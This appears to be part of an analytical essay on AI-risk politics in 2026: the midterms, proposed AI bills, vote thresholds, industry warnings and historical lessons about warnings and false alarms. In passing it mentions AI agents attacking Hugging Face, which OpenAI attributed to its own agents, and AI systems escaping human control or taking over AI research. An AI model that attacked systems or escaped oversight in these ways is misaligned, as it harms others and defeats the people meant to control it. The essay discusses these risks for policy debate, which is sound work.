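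Some sources still give other totals because they were written before the count was finished. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, gives 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats "as of November 1", a date that must be wrong because it is two days before the elections.

It is much harder to say how much AI contributed to this result. The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) names high prices, the war with Iran and corruption as voters' reasons. Cyprus Mail's *North Carolina win gives Democrats biggest US House majority since early 1990s* (2026) doesn't mention AI and attributes the landslide to Trump's handling of the economy and the war, which had raised petrol prices.

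WilmerHale calls AI a newly prominent issue and says candidates from both parties campaigned on it, but the concerns it lists are jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks AI was "maybe the fourth or fifth" most important cause of the backlash against Republicans. Even if he is right, AI did not decide the elections, and perhaps few of the votes it changed had anything to do with extinction.

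Local votes on data centres are more direct evidence, but of a different worry. Sanders said, without giving a source, that voters in 46 of 47 communities chose to limit data centres or halt new ones. Opposition was probably already strong in the communities that put such a question on the ballot. People who object to a data centre's noise or its use of water and power may not care whether AI could escape human control.

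The new majorities matter for AI legislation, whatever produced them, because Democrats will control committees, hearings and subpoenas from January. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, already has a plan for AI safety. California's Scott Wiener, who wrote the frontier AI bills SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House and will be there for the next opportunity to legislate.

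### The proposals waiting for January

| Proposal | Who is behind it | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat | Ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI until federal safety rules exist, create a cabinet-level AI department, and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison |
| Kill-switch bill | John Kennedy, Republican | Require a shutdown mechanism that companies control |
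| Testing and reporting plan | John Thune, Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, Democrat | Make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them |
| Six-principle framework | Maria Cantwell, Democrat | Set enforceable federal safety standards, with independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports |
| CLAIM Act, a discussion draft | Representative Lori Trahan, Democrat | Make developers liable when an AI causes harm by doing something that would be unlawful for a person |
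| Select committee | Senator Ruben Gallego, Democrat | Create a bipartisan Senate committee on AI with subpoena power |
| Anthropic's discussion draft | Anthropic, which pitched it to lawmakers | Regulate catastrophic risks, defined as contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |

The National Law Review also mentions a bipartisan FRONTIER Act and a proposal for the federal government to charter AI companies much as it charters banks. House Democrats have asked five AI companies to voluntarily report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours.

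Unpassed bills expire at the end of each Congress, so sponsors will have to introduce theirs again in January. Still, supporters of a law have far more written down than they had in September. They have not agreed on which measure to pass, and a party divided between a ban and an audit requirement could spend the window for legislation arguing about it.

### Sixty, sixty-seven and 290

A bill first needs a majority in the House, where Democrats can lose 42 of their 260 votes and still pass it. In the Senate, opponents can block a final vote with a filibuster unless 60 senators agree to end debate. If Trump vetoes the bill, overriding him takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

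| Hurdle | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed if all Democrats agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 |
| Senate override | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 |
| House override | 290 | 260 | 30 of about 175 |

Before the elections, Democrats held 47 seats in the Senate and 214 in the House, so an override would have needed 20 Republican senators and 76 Republican representatives. The elections cut both numbers by roughly half or more for the new Congress. But each Democrat who votes no raises the number of Republicans needed by one, and a bill strict enough to satisfy Sanders would probably lose several Democrats.

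Wiblin thinks 60 votes in the Senate are probably within reach, because Republicans such as Hawley and Kennedy have helped lead the push for action. He also finds it encouraging that Republican and Democratic voters feel much the same about AI in polls. However, YouGov found a widening gap between liberals and conservatives on the risk of extinction, which makes those polls less reassuring. Wiblin expects 67 votes to be very hard to get at current levels of concern, unless the rules are too weak to be useful.

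Congress can try to avoid a veto by attaching AI provisions to the annual defence bill or to spending bills, which presidents are reluctant to reject. Wiblin would start with funding for CAISI, the renamed US AI Safety Institute. Senators can also question Trump's nominees about AI before confirming them, and committees can make company employees testify under oath about training runs and unpublished safety tests. None of this requires Trump to change his mind, but it doesn't slow AI development either.

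### The warnings of November

Geoffrey Hinton told Congress it had "maybe a year" to act. Two more industry figures spoke up on 22 November. One of them, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for shared measures of AI progress and of how well people can monitor AI systems, so that labs could decide when it was safe to advance (People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*).

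Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote the same day that superintelligence was arriving and that humanity might not keep control of a system a thousand times more capable than people. He had just seen a mathematician at Anthropic claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with Claude's help, though nobody had yet verified the proof.

Wang urged the industry to act differently but did not say that Meta would slow down or that governments should force it to. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, complained that Wang offered no solution. Like Coxon's post, Wang's drew attention to a problem and left others to decide what to demand. Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted to pause advanced AI and said Congress couldn't wait until 2027, and Sanders told the new Democratic majority to ban superintelligence.

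### Amodei's draft rules

Amodei aimed more directly at legislators. His essay of 30 November came eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut and about five weeks before the new Congress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of advanced models.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models and could block dangerous ones.
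- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with much the same access as employees.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build a better one.
- Models that passed certain levels of capability would need matching improvements in safety before their makers could go further.

He wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they complied.

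Anthropic adopted its own, much shorter waiting period of 14 days. It had also put off the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January, the six-week delay that made headlines. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company used the time to move staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security problems.

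*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, reports that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay to investors in a filing of 26 October, and points out that outsiders never saw the original schedule. If the post is right about the filing, the delay was real, but Amodei announced it as news a month later, when it would help his argument. Such timing is ordinary in politics, but it gives people who distrust the labs another reason to do so.

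A more important objection is that the delay would be short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the waiting periods into the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had written in September about gaining "an extra year or two". The delays were short because researchers could keep using the previous AI system, which was only slightly worse. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but this reason is hard to dismiss.

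In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supported most of the proposals but doubted that risk reports would restrain a company determined to game them. Casar said that laws were better than blog posts and that he and Sanders had a bill ready, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

Despite these weaknesses, Amodei used the essay to tell members of a new Congress what to put in a bill before they met. Hansen and Coxon had not done this in their warnings.

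### OpenAI's response and Sanders's speech

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued that AI labs should agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and raise those limits as safety methods and people's own capabilities improve. They wrote that even a system that shared human values might escape control if people could no longer understand it. They proposed measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word of a text.

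According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the main difference between the two plans is that OpenAI relied on an agreement between labs and gave governments no specific role, while Amodei wanted a law. OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Pachocki himself had admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's proposal is therefore further from being a bill than Amodei's. But the company also complained that it was making costly safety decisions without knowing whether rivals did the same, a good answer to Sacks's advice that labs slow down by themselves.

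On 2 December Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a long address posted on X, which NDTV Profit reproduced. He drew most of his case from the industry, quoting Hinton, Bengio, Amodei, Wang, Pachocki and Evan Hubinger, along with a letter that insiders had published in July. He was using that letter five months later to argue for a particular bill, which is some evidence that warnings can last.

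Sanders recalled recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email, and a multi-day outage in a classified National Security Agency system. He mentioned these alongside reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks and warned that such events could be just the beginning. He did not say outright that AI had caused the outages, and they should not count as AI incidents without evidence that it did. He also said that Anthropic had delayed its model for fear that it would escape human control. Amodei had given a milder reason for the delay, which was to hold the company to a higher standard of safety.

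Sagan's Kuwait forecast suggests that if the outages turn out to have had an ordinary cause, opponents of the bill can use them even against its strongest arguments.

### The case for a narrow law

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects Trump's veto to block a pause or any other heavy regulation, and sees this as an opportunity for a restrained law that addresses voters' concerns. It wants the law to define catastrophe clearly, as Anthropic's draft does, and to require the government to persuade a judge before shutting down any model. Otherwise, it argues, a president could use safety powers to punish companies whose models produce output he dislikes.

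Cato also wants to clarify who is liable when an AI agent causes harm inside the company that made it. Employers are normally liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of work, but existing law does not treat agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face the same way. Trahan's draft deals with a similar gap, so a bargain may be possible. State laws are harder to agree on, because Cato wants federal rules to replace them, at least on AI development, while most Democrats and Amodei want federal rules to set a minimum.

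Supporters of strict regulation have reason to share Cato's worry about presidential power, since Trump's administration would enforce any law passed before 2029. But Cato would also put the burden of proof on the government, which is roughly the reverse of Huw Price's rule. A court can judge whether a model has helped someone attack a power station, but it would have much more trouble judging a model that has caused no harm yet and that its own makers say they can't fully monitor.

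The practical argument for narrow measures is that they might pass. The National Law Review rates children's online safety and chip export controls as the most likely to. Wiblin would add whistleblower protection, incident reports and security against model theft, some of which he thinks could win 70 or more Senate votes. He wants Congress to pass them but considers them far from enough, because they wouldn't give companies time to check their systems before AI takes over AI research. He guesses that Congress won't pass a law that gives companies that time without another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation.

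## Warn early, wait for an event, or prepare for one

If Rob Wiblin is right that Congress won't make AI companies slow down without another shocking event, campaigners have to decide what to do until it comes. Some want to keep warning as loudly as they can. Others fear that early warnings will wear out the public's patience. Still others want to spend the time preparing, so that people draw the right conclusion when the event happens.

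### The case for warning early

MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced the best-known argument against waiting, Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Yudkowsky starts with a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, while those with two actors pretending not to care responded 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky thinks the students were more afraid of looking foolish than of the fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone hears it, so people can leave without looking foolish.

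Yudkowsky expected AI to produce many warning signs but no event that everyone would accept as an alarm. People can explain away any impressive result, as they did when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997 and many concluded that chess was easier than they had thought. Experts can't be relied on to sound the alarm either. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he produced one. People who wait until the danger is beyond dispute will therefore act too late. Yudkowsky also doubted that institutions which had ignored a danger would handle it well once something frightened them.

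He was writing mainly about when researchers should start working on AI safety, and his argument is stronger there than for public warnings, because a researcher can start without an audience. He was right that no single event would settle the debate, but another of his predictions looks doubtful. He thought people would be nervous about calling advanced AI imminent until almost the end, yet by 2026 lab heads and senators were doing so openly. The prediction could still hold if 2026 is almost the end.

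The smoke experiment suggests another reason to speak early. If people stay quiet because everyone else looks calm, each person who visibly reacts makes it easier for the next to react. The organisers of the 2023 extinction statement hoped for this effect, and Evan Hubinger's support may have had a similar one for Jacob Coxon.

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development add that the cause of a disaster isn't obvious to the public. Suppose an AI system running intensive-care equipment kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have settled on an explanation or lost interest. On this view, an event persuades only those who already understand why an AI might do such a thing, so hoping for an accident is useless as well as callous. These campaigners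 prefer to teach people about the danger in general, because audiences mistake specific scenarios for predictions, as happened with *AI 2027*.

A small incident can even reassure people. Before the *Challenger* disaster, NASA's managers had seen seals damaged on shuttle flights that landed safely, and they kept approving launches. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that an AI clumsy enough to be caught would be much weaker than a superintelligence, so people might learn the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, the labs could say they needed to quickly build a better AI for pandemic defence.

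A more hopeful essay, *Warning Shots*, argues that no disaster is necessary. It says people already care but haven't been paying attention, so smaller incidents and deliberate efforts such as open letters could be enough. The events of autumn 2026 only partly support this, since Americans paid attention but Congress passed no law.

### The case for holding back

In June 2023, a few weeks after the extinction statement, one researcher who took the risk seriously worried publicly that the campaign had succeeded too early. The researcher thought AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away, and expected that by 2028 people would have enjoyed AI's benefits and seen some of its ordinary harms, but nothing close to extinction. The 2023 warnings would then look silly just as the most dangerous period began, and politicians who had spoken up would be embarrassed.

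The researcher thought campaigners should still speak out, but should say plainly that nobody knew when such systems would arrive and explain why some choices couldn't wait. The researcher also thought they should cooperate with people who worked on AI's present harms, who might soon look like the ones who had been right.

One commenter replied that AI would keep doing new and impressive things even if the worst danger was decades off, so few people would look back on 2023 as a false alarm. The researcher called this a strong counterargument. But another commenter expected people who benefited from AI to treat the lack of a catastrophe as proof that the warnings had been foolish.

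So far the optimistic reply has held up better for the public. Pew found the same level of concern about AI in June 2026 as in August 2023. Some officials were less forgiving. Sriram Krishnan, for example, felt misled when Daniel Kokotajlo moved his forecast back. Politicians were less receptive to warnings in 2024 and 2025, but more because of a new president and competition with China than because of any failed prediction, so this is poor evidence that they had tired of the 2023 warnings.

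A date makes a warning easier to discredit. The extinction statement gave no date, so critics can't point to a missed deadline. Coxon wrote that AI *could* kill everyone by 2030. If humanity is still here in 2031, critics will be able to quote his post against the next person who resigns, even though he didn't say it would happen.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Weather researchers have studied this question using real warnings. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning forecasters confirmed no tornado in the warned area during the warned period. This share is called the false-alarm ratio.

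*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornado casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where the false-alarm ratio was higher, other things being equal. A one-standard-deviation rise in the ratio increased expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and injuries by 14 to 32 percent.

Simmons and Sutter's casualty counts couldn't show what people did when they heard a warning. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked 804 people in counties that had recently had tornado warnings, and found that people took less protective action where false alarms were more common. But nearly two-thirds of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at only 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, and the ratings didn't reliably follow the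 actual false alarm ratio. People can't easily become cynical about false alarms they haven't noticed, so something else about those counties may explain the result. Trainor and colleagues themselves urged caution.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found no link between a county's actual false alarm ratio and whether residents said they had protected themselves. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had, the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. 58 percent said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen next time, though 44 percent said it would make them more critical.

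The surveys could easily have missed a cry-wolf effect because they covered so few counties with reliable warnings. The average false-alarm ratio in respondents' counties was almost 90 percent, and about 30 percent of respondents lived where every warning had been false.

Trainor and colleagues report that most earlier research, including studies of hurricanes and floods, found no cry-wolf effect. False alarms may well lead to some deaths, but none of these studies found that the public had stopped listening to warnings.

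The findings apply only partly to AI. A tornado warning proves right or wrong within about an hour, and people in tornado country hear many of them. A correct prediction of human extinction would leave nobody to credit it, so anyone alive will have seen only failed ones, however great the danger was. The record of past predictions is therefore a very poor guide to the next one. People also have more reason to look for an excuse to ignore a warning about AI, because halting AI could mean giving up a great deal, while taking shelter from a tornado takes a few minutes.

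Many of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed distinguished between a reasonable warning that happened not to come true and one they considered careless or dishonest. This finding probably does apply here, so campaigners who admit their uncertainty when they give a warning may be easier to forgive if it doesn't come true.

An early warning can be worthwhile even if its failure would make later warnings less effective. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a warning after a future event would have a 30 percent chance of producing action, and that a failed early warning would cut this to 24 percent. If the early warning has a probability *a* of producing action, the total chance of success is *a* + (1 − *a*) × 0.24, which exceeds 0.30 whenever *a* is above about 8 percent. An early warning that will probably fail can therefore still be the better choice, provided that it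 does no other damage, such as encouraging a rival to build the technology faster.

### The case for preparing

*Preparing for a Warning Shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who worry about AI have neglected what to do when an incident happens. Early writers often expected an AI to seem safe until it was strong enough to defeat humans, which would make such preparation pointless. The essay considers that scenario less likely now. Current systems are very good at some tasks and bad at others, so one might overestimate its abilities and fail publicly. Governments find it easier to respond to a demonstrated failure than to a forecast, but they could respond well or badly, and work done beforehand might determine which.

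Supporters of this strategy want to draft laws in advance, decide who will brief officials, and recruit respected people to explain the event. They also want better ways to detect incidents, because the companies with the best evidence have the most to lose by disclosing it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes one such project, the institute's framework for tracking signs that people are losing control of AI and reporting them to policymakers.

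A comment in the LessWrong discussion *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests asking politicians and military leaders to agree in advance that a particular event would be a tipping point. Otherwise they can always decide afterwards that it wasn't serious enough. Dario Amodei, quoted in *Preparing for a Warning Shot*, said that much stronger action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger" than existed at the time. People could argue for a long time about whether an incident meets that condition.

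The earlier cases support preparation fairly well. The atomic scientists had formed groups before Hiroshima, and diplomats had arranged further talks on CFCs before anyone reported the ozone hole. The response to Chernobyl is another good example. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and fallout over much of Europe gave other governments a reason to hurry. By the end of September, governments had adopted two conventions, one on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents and one on helping countries affected by them. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and lawyers, and the Soviet Union was already a member.

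Smaller events can help lay this groundwork. After the Three Mile Island accident, the American nuclear industry created an organisation in which power companies inspected one another's plants. No treaty followed, but after Chernobyl, operators around the world used that organisation as a model for an international body.

Some supporters of preparation want a plan for the first 72 hours, because they think people tend to keep believing the first plausible explanation of a crisis. The cases give little support for such a tight deadline. Senator McMahon introduced his bill four months after Hiroshima, and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which came out quickly, reached far fewer people than Coxon's later post.

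People who have a plan ready for a disaster may begin to hope for one, or exaggerate minor incidents so that they can use the plan. Audiences may also interpret the same event differently. A second essay called *Warning Shots* argues that political groups now live in separate realities, each with its own news. If so, preparing one explanation for everybody won't be enough. The gap between liberals and conservatives on extinction is already widening.

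### Eight criteria and four events

In 2026, researchers who want AI companies to stop advancing the technology published eight criteria for an event that would lead to effective action:

- *Likely:* such an event could plausibly happen.
- *Timely:* it leaves enough time to respond.
- *Visceral:* people feel it and remember it.
- *Sudden:* it happens quickly enough that people don't get used to it.
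- *Unexpected:* it contradicts what the audience believed.
- *Attributed to AI:* people believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did.
- *Provoking backlash:* it turns people against further AI development instead of making them want more.
- *Response available:* someone well placed already has a workable policy.

The researchers applied these criteria to several possible disasters and concluded that it was possible none would work. An AI-made pandemic would be horrifying, but scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from, and proving that an AI had helped design a virus could be harder. Governments would also want AI's help in fighting the pandemic. A cyberattack that cut off an essential service would get people's attention, as the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline did by causing petrol shortages in the American Southeast. But AI companies would answer that defenders need the same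 abilities as attackers.

The criteria can also be applied to past events. In the table, "attributed" means that people blamed the technology involved. All four events meet the first criterion because they occurred.

| | Hiroshima, 1945 | Ozone hole, 1985 | GPT-4's release, 2023 | Hugging Face attack, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timely | Uncertain: the Soviet Union had no bomb yet, but the alliance was breaking up | Pass: losses over populated regions were still small | Pass: the model was too weak to cause a catastrophe | Uncertain: nobody knows how long people will be able to contain such agents |
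| Visceral | Pass: one bomb destroyed a city | Uncertain: it hurt nobody, but maps made it visible | Uncertain: it unsettled some users but did no obvious damage | Fail: the damage was hard to picture |
| Sudden | Pass: it happened in one morning | Uncertain: the loss built up over years, but the news was sudden | Pass: OpenAI released it on a single day | Pass: it became news within days |
| Unexpected | Pass: the project had been secret | Pass: scientists' models had not predicted it | Uncertain: ChatGPT had already surprised people | Uncertain: specialists had predicted such attacks, but most people had not |
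| Attributed | Pass: the US government announced the bomb | Uncertain: proof that CFCs were responsible came later | Pass: it was plainly an AI product | Pass: OpenAI said its agents were responsible |
| Backlash | Fail: most Americans wanted to keep the bomb | Pass: it gave nobody a reason to want more CFCs | Uncertain: it led to the pause letter, but also to rival models | Uncertain: most Americans favoured a slowdown, but repeated polls barely moved |
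| Response available | Uncertain: the scientists had ideas, but the government had no plan until 1946 | Pass: governments had already agreed to reopen talks | Uncertain: the pause proposal came quickly, but the details came later | Fail: Congress had no agreed bill |

Hiroshima and the ozone hole each pass four of the seven criteria in the table, yet only the ozone hole was followed by a treaty limiting the technology. Counting the criteria an event passes is therefore a bad way to predict its effects. The ozone hole was far less shocking than Hiroshima, but it is the only one of the four events that passes both of the last two criteria.

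The researchers left out the last criterion when they graded possible AI disasters because it doesn't depend on the event itself. That makes sense for comparing events, but it is the criterion campaigners can influence most. In these cases, it seems to matter at least as much as how frightening the event was.

Hindsight makes these grades look better founded than they are. "Backlash" is close to being an outcome, so nobody could have graded Hiroshima on it with much confidence before pollsters asked Americans what they wanted to do with the bomb. Even the ozone hole's success is partly in doubt, because it may have done little to bring about the Montreal Protocol.

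### Two tests from biology

The first restrictions on genetic engineering show that a warning can work before any accident has happened. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result in bacteria. Some worried that they might create bacteria that could spread cancer genes or resist antibiotics. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until they understood the risks better. Nobody had fallen ill, but researchers seem to have complied. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with safety measures matched to the danger. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976.

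The request was narrow and temporary, and the people who made it would bear some of the burden. Few laboratories could do these experiments, and most of those depended on public grants. The 2023 pause letter asked much more of companies that were competing for large profits, and their leaders hadn't written it.

In 2014, by contrast, accidents came first. Scientists had been arguing since 2011 about "gain-of-function" experiments, which can make a virus more dangerous or contagious in order to study it. Two groups had made a deadly bird flu spread between ferrets through the air, and flu researchers had voluntarily paused such work for about a year. In the summer of 2014, a series of mistakes at US government laboratories became public. Workers may have been exposed to live anthrax, a laboratory had shipped a flu sample contaminated with the deadly bird flu, and somebody found forgotten vials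 of smallpox in a storeroom.

On 14 July, days after the last of these disclosures, a group of scientists called for limits on experiments that could create new pandemic viruses until somebody had assessed the risks properly. In October the White House paused new federal funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause lasted until December 2017.

The accidents are good evidence for preparing for an event. None of them involved a gain-of-function experiment or caused an outbreak, but critics of the research could still use them because they showed that even leading laboratories made mistakes, and the critics had spent three years explaining why such mistakes would matter.

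In both cases, the audience was small and could act by itself. Berg's group needed other biologists to cooperate, and the critics of gain-of-function research needed a decision from the government that funded it. Neither needed Congress to pass a law, and Rishi Sunak didn't need legislation to host a summit. A warning with no accident to point to therefore has a better chance with a small audience that can act by itself than with a whole legislature.

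### When alarm speeds up a race

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The launch injured nobody, but a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead to the United States. Within a year, the US government had created NASA and a new military research agency, and Congress had approved a large spending programme for science education. American politicians complained of a "missile gap", although the United States turned out to be ahead.

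Sputnik meets many of the eight criteria because it was sudden, surprised the public and had an obvious source. But Americans concluded from it that they needed more rockets. Commentators called the release of DeepSeek's R1 a "Sputnik moment" for AI, and American officials drew a similar conclusion.

Warnings can have this effect too. Leo Szilard's 1939 letter warned that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and it helped start the project he later tried to restrain. Germany never came close to building one. Anyone who tells a government that AI could overpower humanity is also telling it that AI might overpower an enemy, and some officials will be more interested in the second point.

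Fear doesn't always work this way. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up an emergency communications link and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Both governments had feared the same war, whereas Sputnik alarmed only one side.

This suggests that campaigners should stress the danger that nobody could control a superintelligence, not even the country that built it, and say less about who is ahead. That may not be enough. JD Vance still feared a one-sided pause after reading a version of this argument in *AI 2027*, and Niels Bohr's appeal to a shared danger did not persuade Roosevelt or Churchill.

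### What the comparison can't settle

Most of these cases, like James Hansen's 1988 hearing, are famous because something came of them. Some of the warnings that nobody acted on surely also followed an alarming event and came with a good proposal. Without knowing how often such warnings fail, nobody can say how much an event or a proposal improves the odds that people will act. Carl Sagan's Kuwait forecast is well known because it was wrong, and it may make failed predictions seem more damaging than they usually are.

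Campaigners tend to speak when they already expect people to listen, so the timing of warnings isn't random, and good timing looks more powerful than it is. They also learn from one another, so the cases aren't independent. The organisers of the 2023 pause letter discussed the Franck Report, and writers on AI disasters study Chernobyl and the ozone hole.

Another problem, Yudkowsky points out, is that people who know how a story ended also know which signs mattered. In the summer of 1985, nobody could have been sure that the ozone hole would be remembered as a turning point. In ten years, the Hugging Face attack may look like just as obvious a turning point, or most people may have forgotten it.

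Accidental timing would give a fairer test. *AI 2027*, for example, happened to coincide with the news about Trump's tariffs. Researchers could estimate how much the date matters by collecting many warnings whose dates had been fixed in advance and comparing those that coincided with unrelated big news to those that didn't. They would need to include the warnings that everyone ignored.

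## Policymakers and the public as audiences

Experiments can compare how people react to different messages, because researchers randomly assign which message each person reads. Historical cases don't allow this comparison, because each audience heard only one message. A few experiments have tested AI warnings on members of the public. Evidence about policymakers is more limited, and most of it comes from people who were trying to persuade them.

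### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether extinction warnings crowd out concern about present harms, which neither *Nature*'s editors nor Price did. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across topics.

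The table gives the average effect of the existential headlines. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after correction for testing many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
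| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about anything else. The strongest support for *Nature*'s editors is a fall in concern of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. Study 3, which had more participants, found no such fall.

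Even after reading about existential threats, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if one of them could end humanity. Perhaps some didn't take the question literally.

Survey respondents can rate every danger as serious, but newspapers have limited front-page space and parliamentary committees have limited time for hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the effect on institutions, funding and regulators an open question. *Nature*'s editors could therefore be right that the warnings distract ministers, even if they are wrong about readers.

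### Which message makes people want to act?

Becoming more worried is different from wanting to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and their paper argues for mobilising the public about AI risk.

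The survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four random messages and picked the most and least compelling. They therefore had to choose, whereas a rating scale would have let them approve of every message. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, while inequality, mental health and existential risk did badly. Existential risk came last overall, but respondents aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

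The paper recommends talking about harms close to people's lives, namely jobs, relationships and mental health. Its own test gives little support for focusing on mental health. One message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the theme's score, but mental health averaged only zero even without it. Trippenbach and colleagues have better evidence from search data. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, then rose in late August 2025 after news stories about suicides linked to chatbots.

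Some writers think extinction warnings fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and pay more attention to things they can relate to their own lives. They treat *The Day After* as an exception because many people in 1983 could remember bombed cities. But the film changed few opinions about nuclear war, so it may not be an exception.

People who choose a message in a survey also may not act on it. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely thought of a political response, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. If they did organise, they might ask for retraining schemes or unemployment pay, which wouldn't stop anyone from building a superintelligence. The test took place in October 2025, nine months before the Hugging Face attack, so the answers might be different now.

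*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* gives the best reply from those who want to name extinction plainly. Its author, García Martínez, runs the parliamentary work of ControlAI, a British nonprofit that wants to prohibit superintelligence. When her group first showed its campaign statement to politicians and their staff, they told her, "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." More than 100 parliamentarians later supported it. She argues that campaigners shouldn't give up a central claim because a few early listeners disliked it. A group that changes its message for each audience also loses trust, since people will notice the inconsistency.

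The Seismic survey had many respondents, but it measured their reactions to single sentences, while García Martínez usually had 45 minutes to explain her claim. Both results could be right, since extinction may work poorly as a petition slogan even if people accept the claim after a conversation.

### A book talk at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied a longer exposure to the argument. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, discussed the case with him and raised objections for about 35 minutes. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

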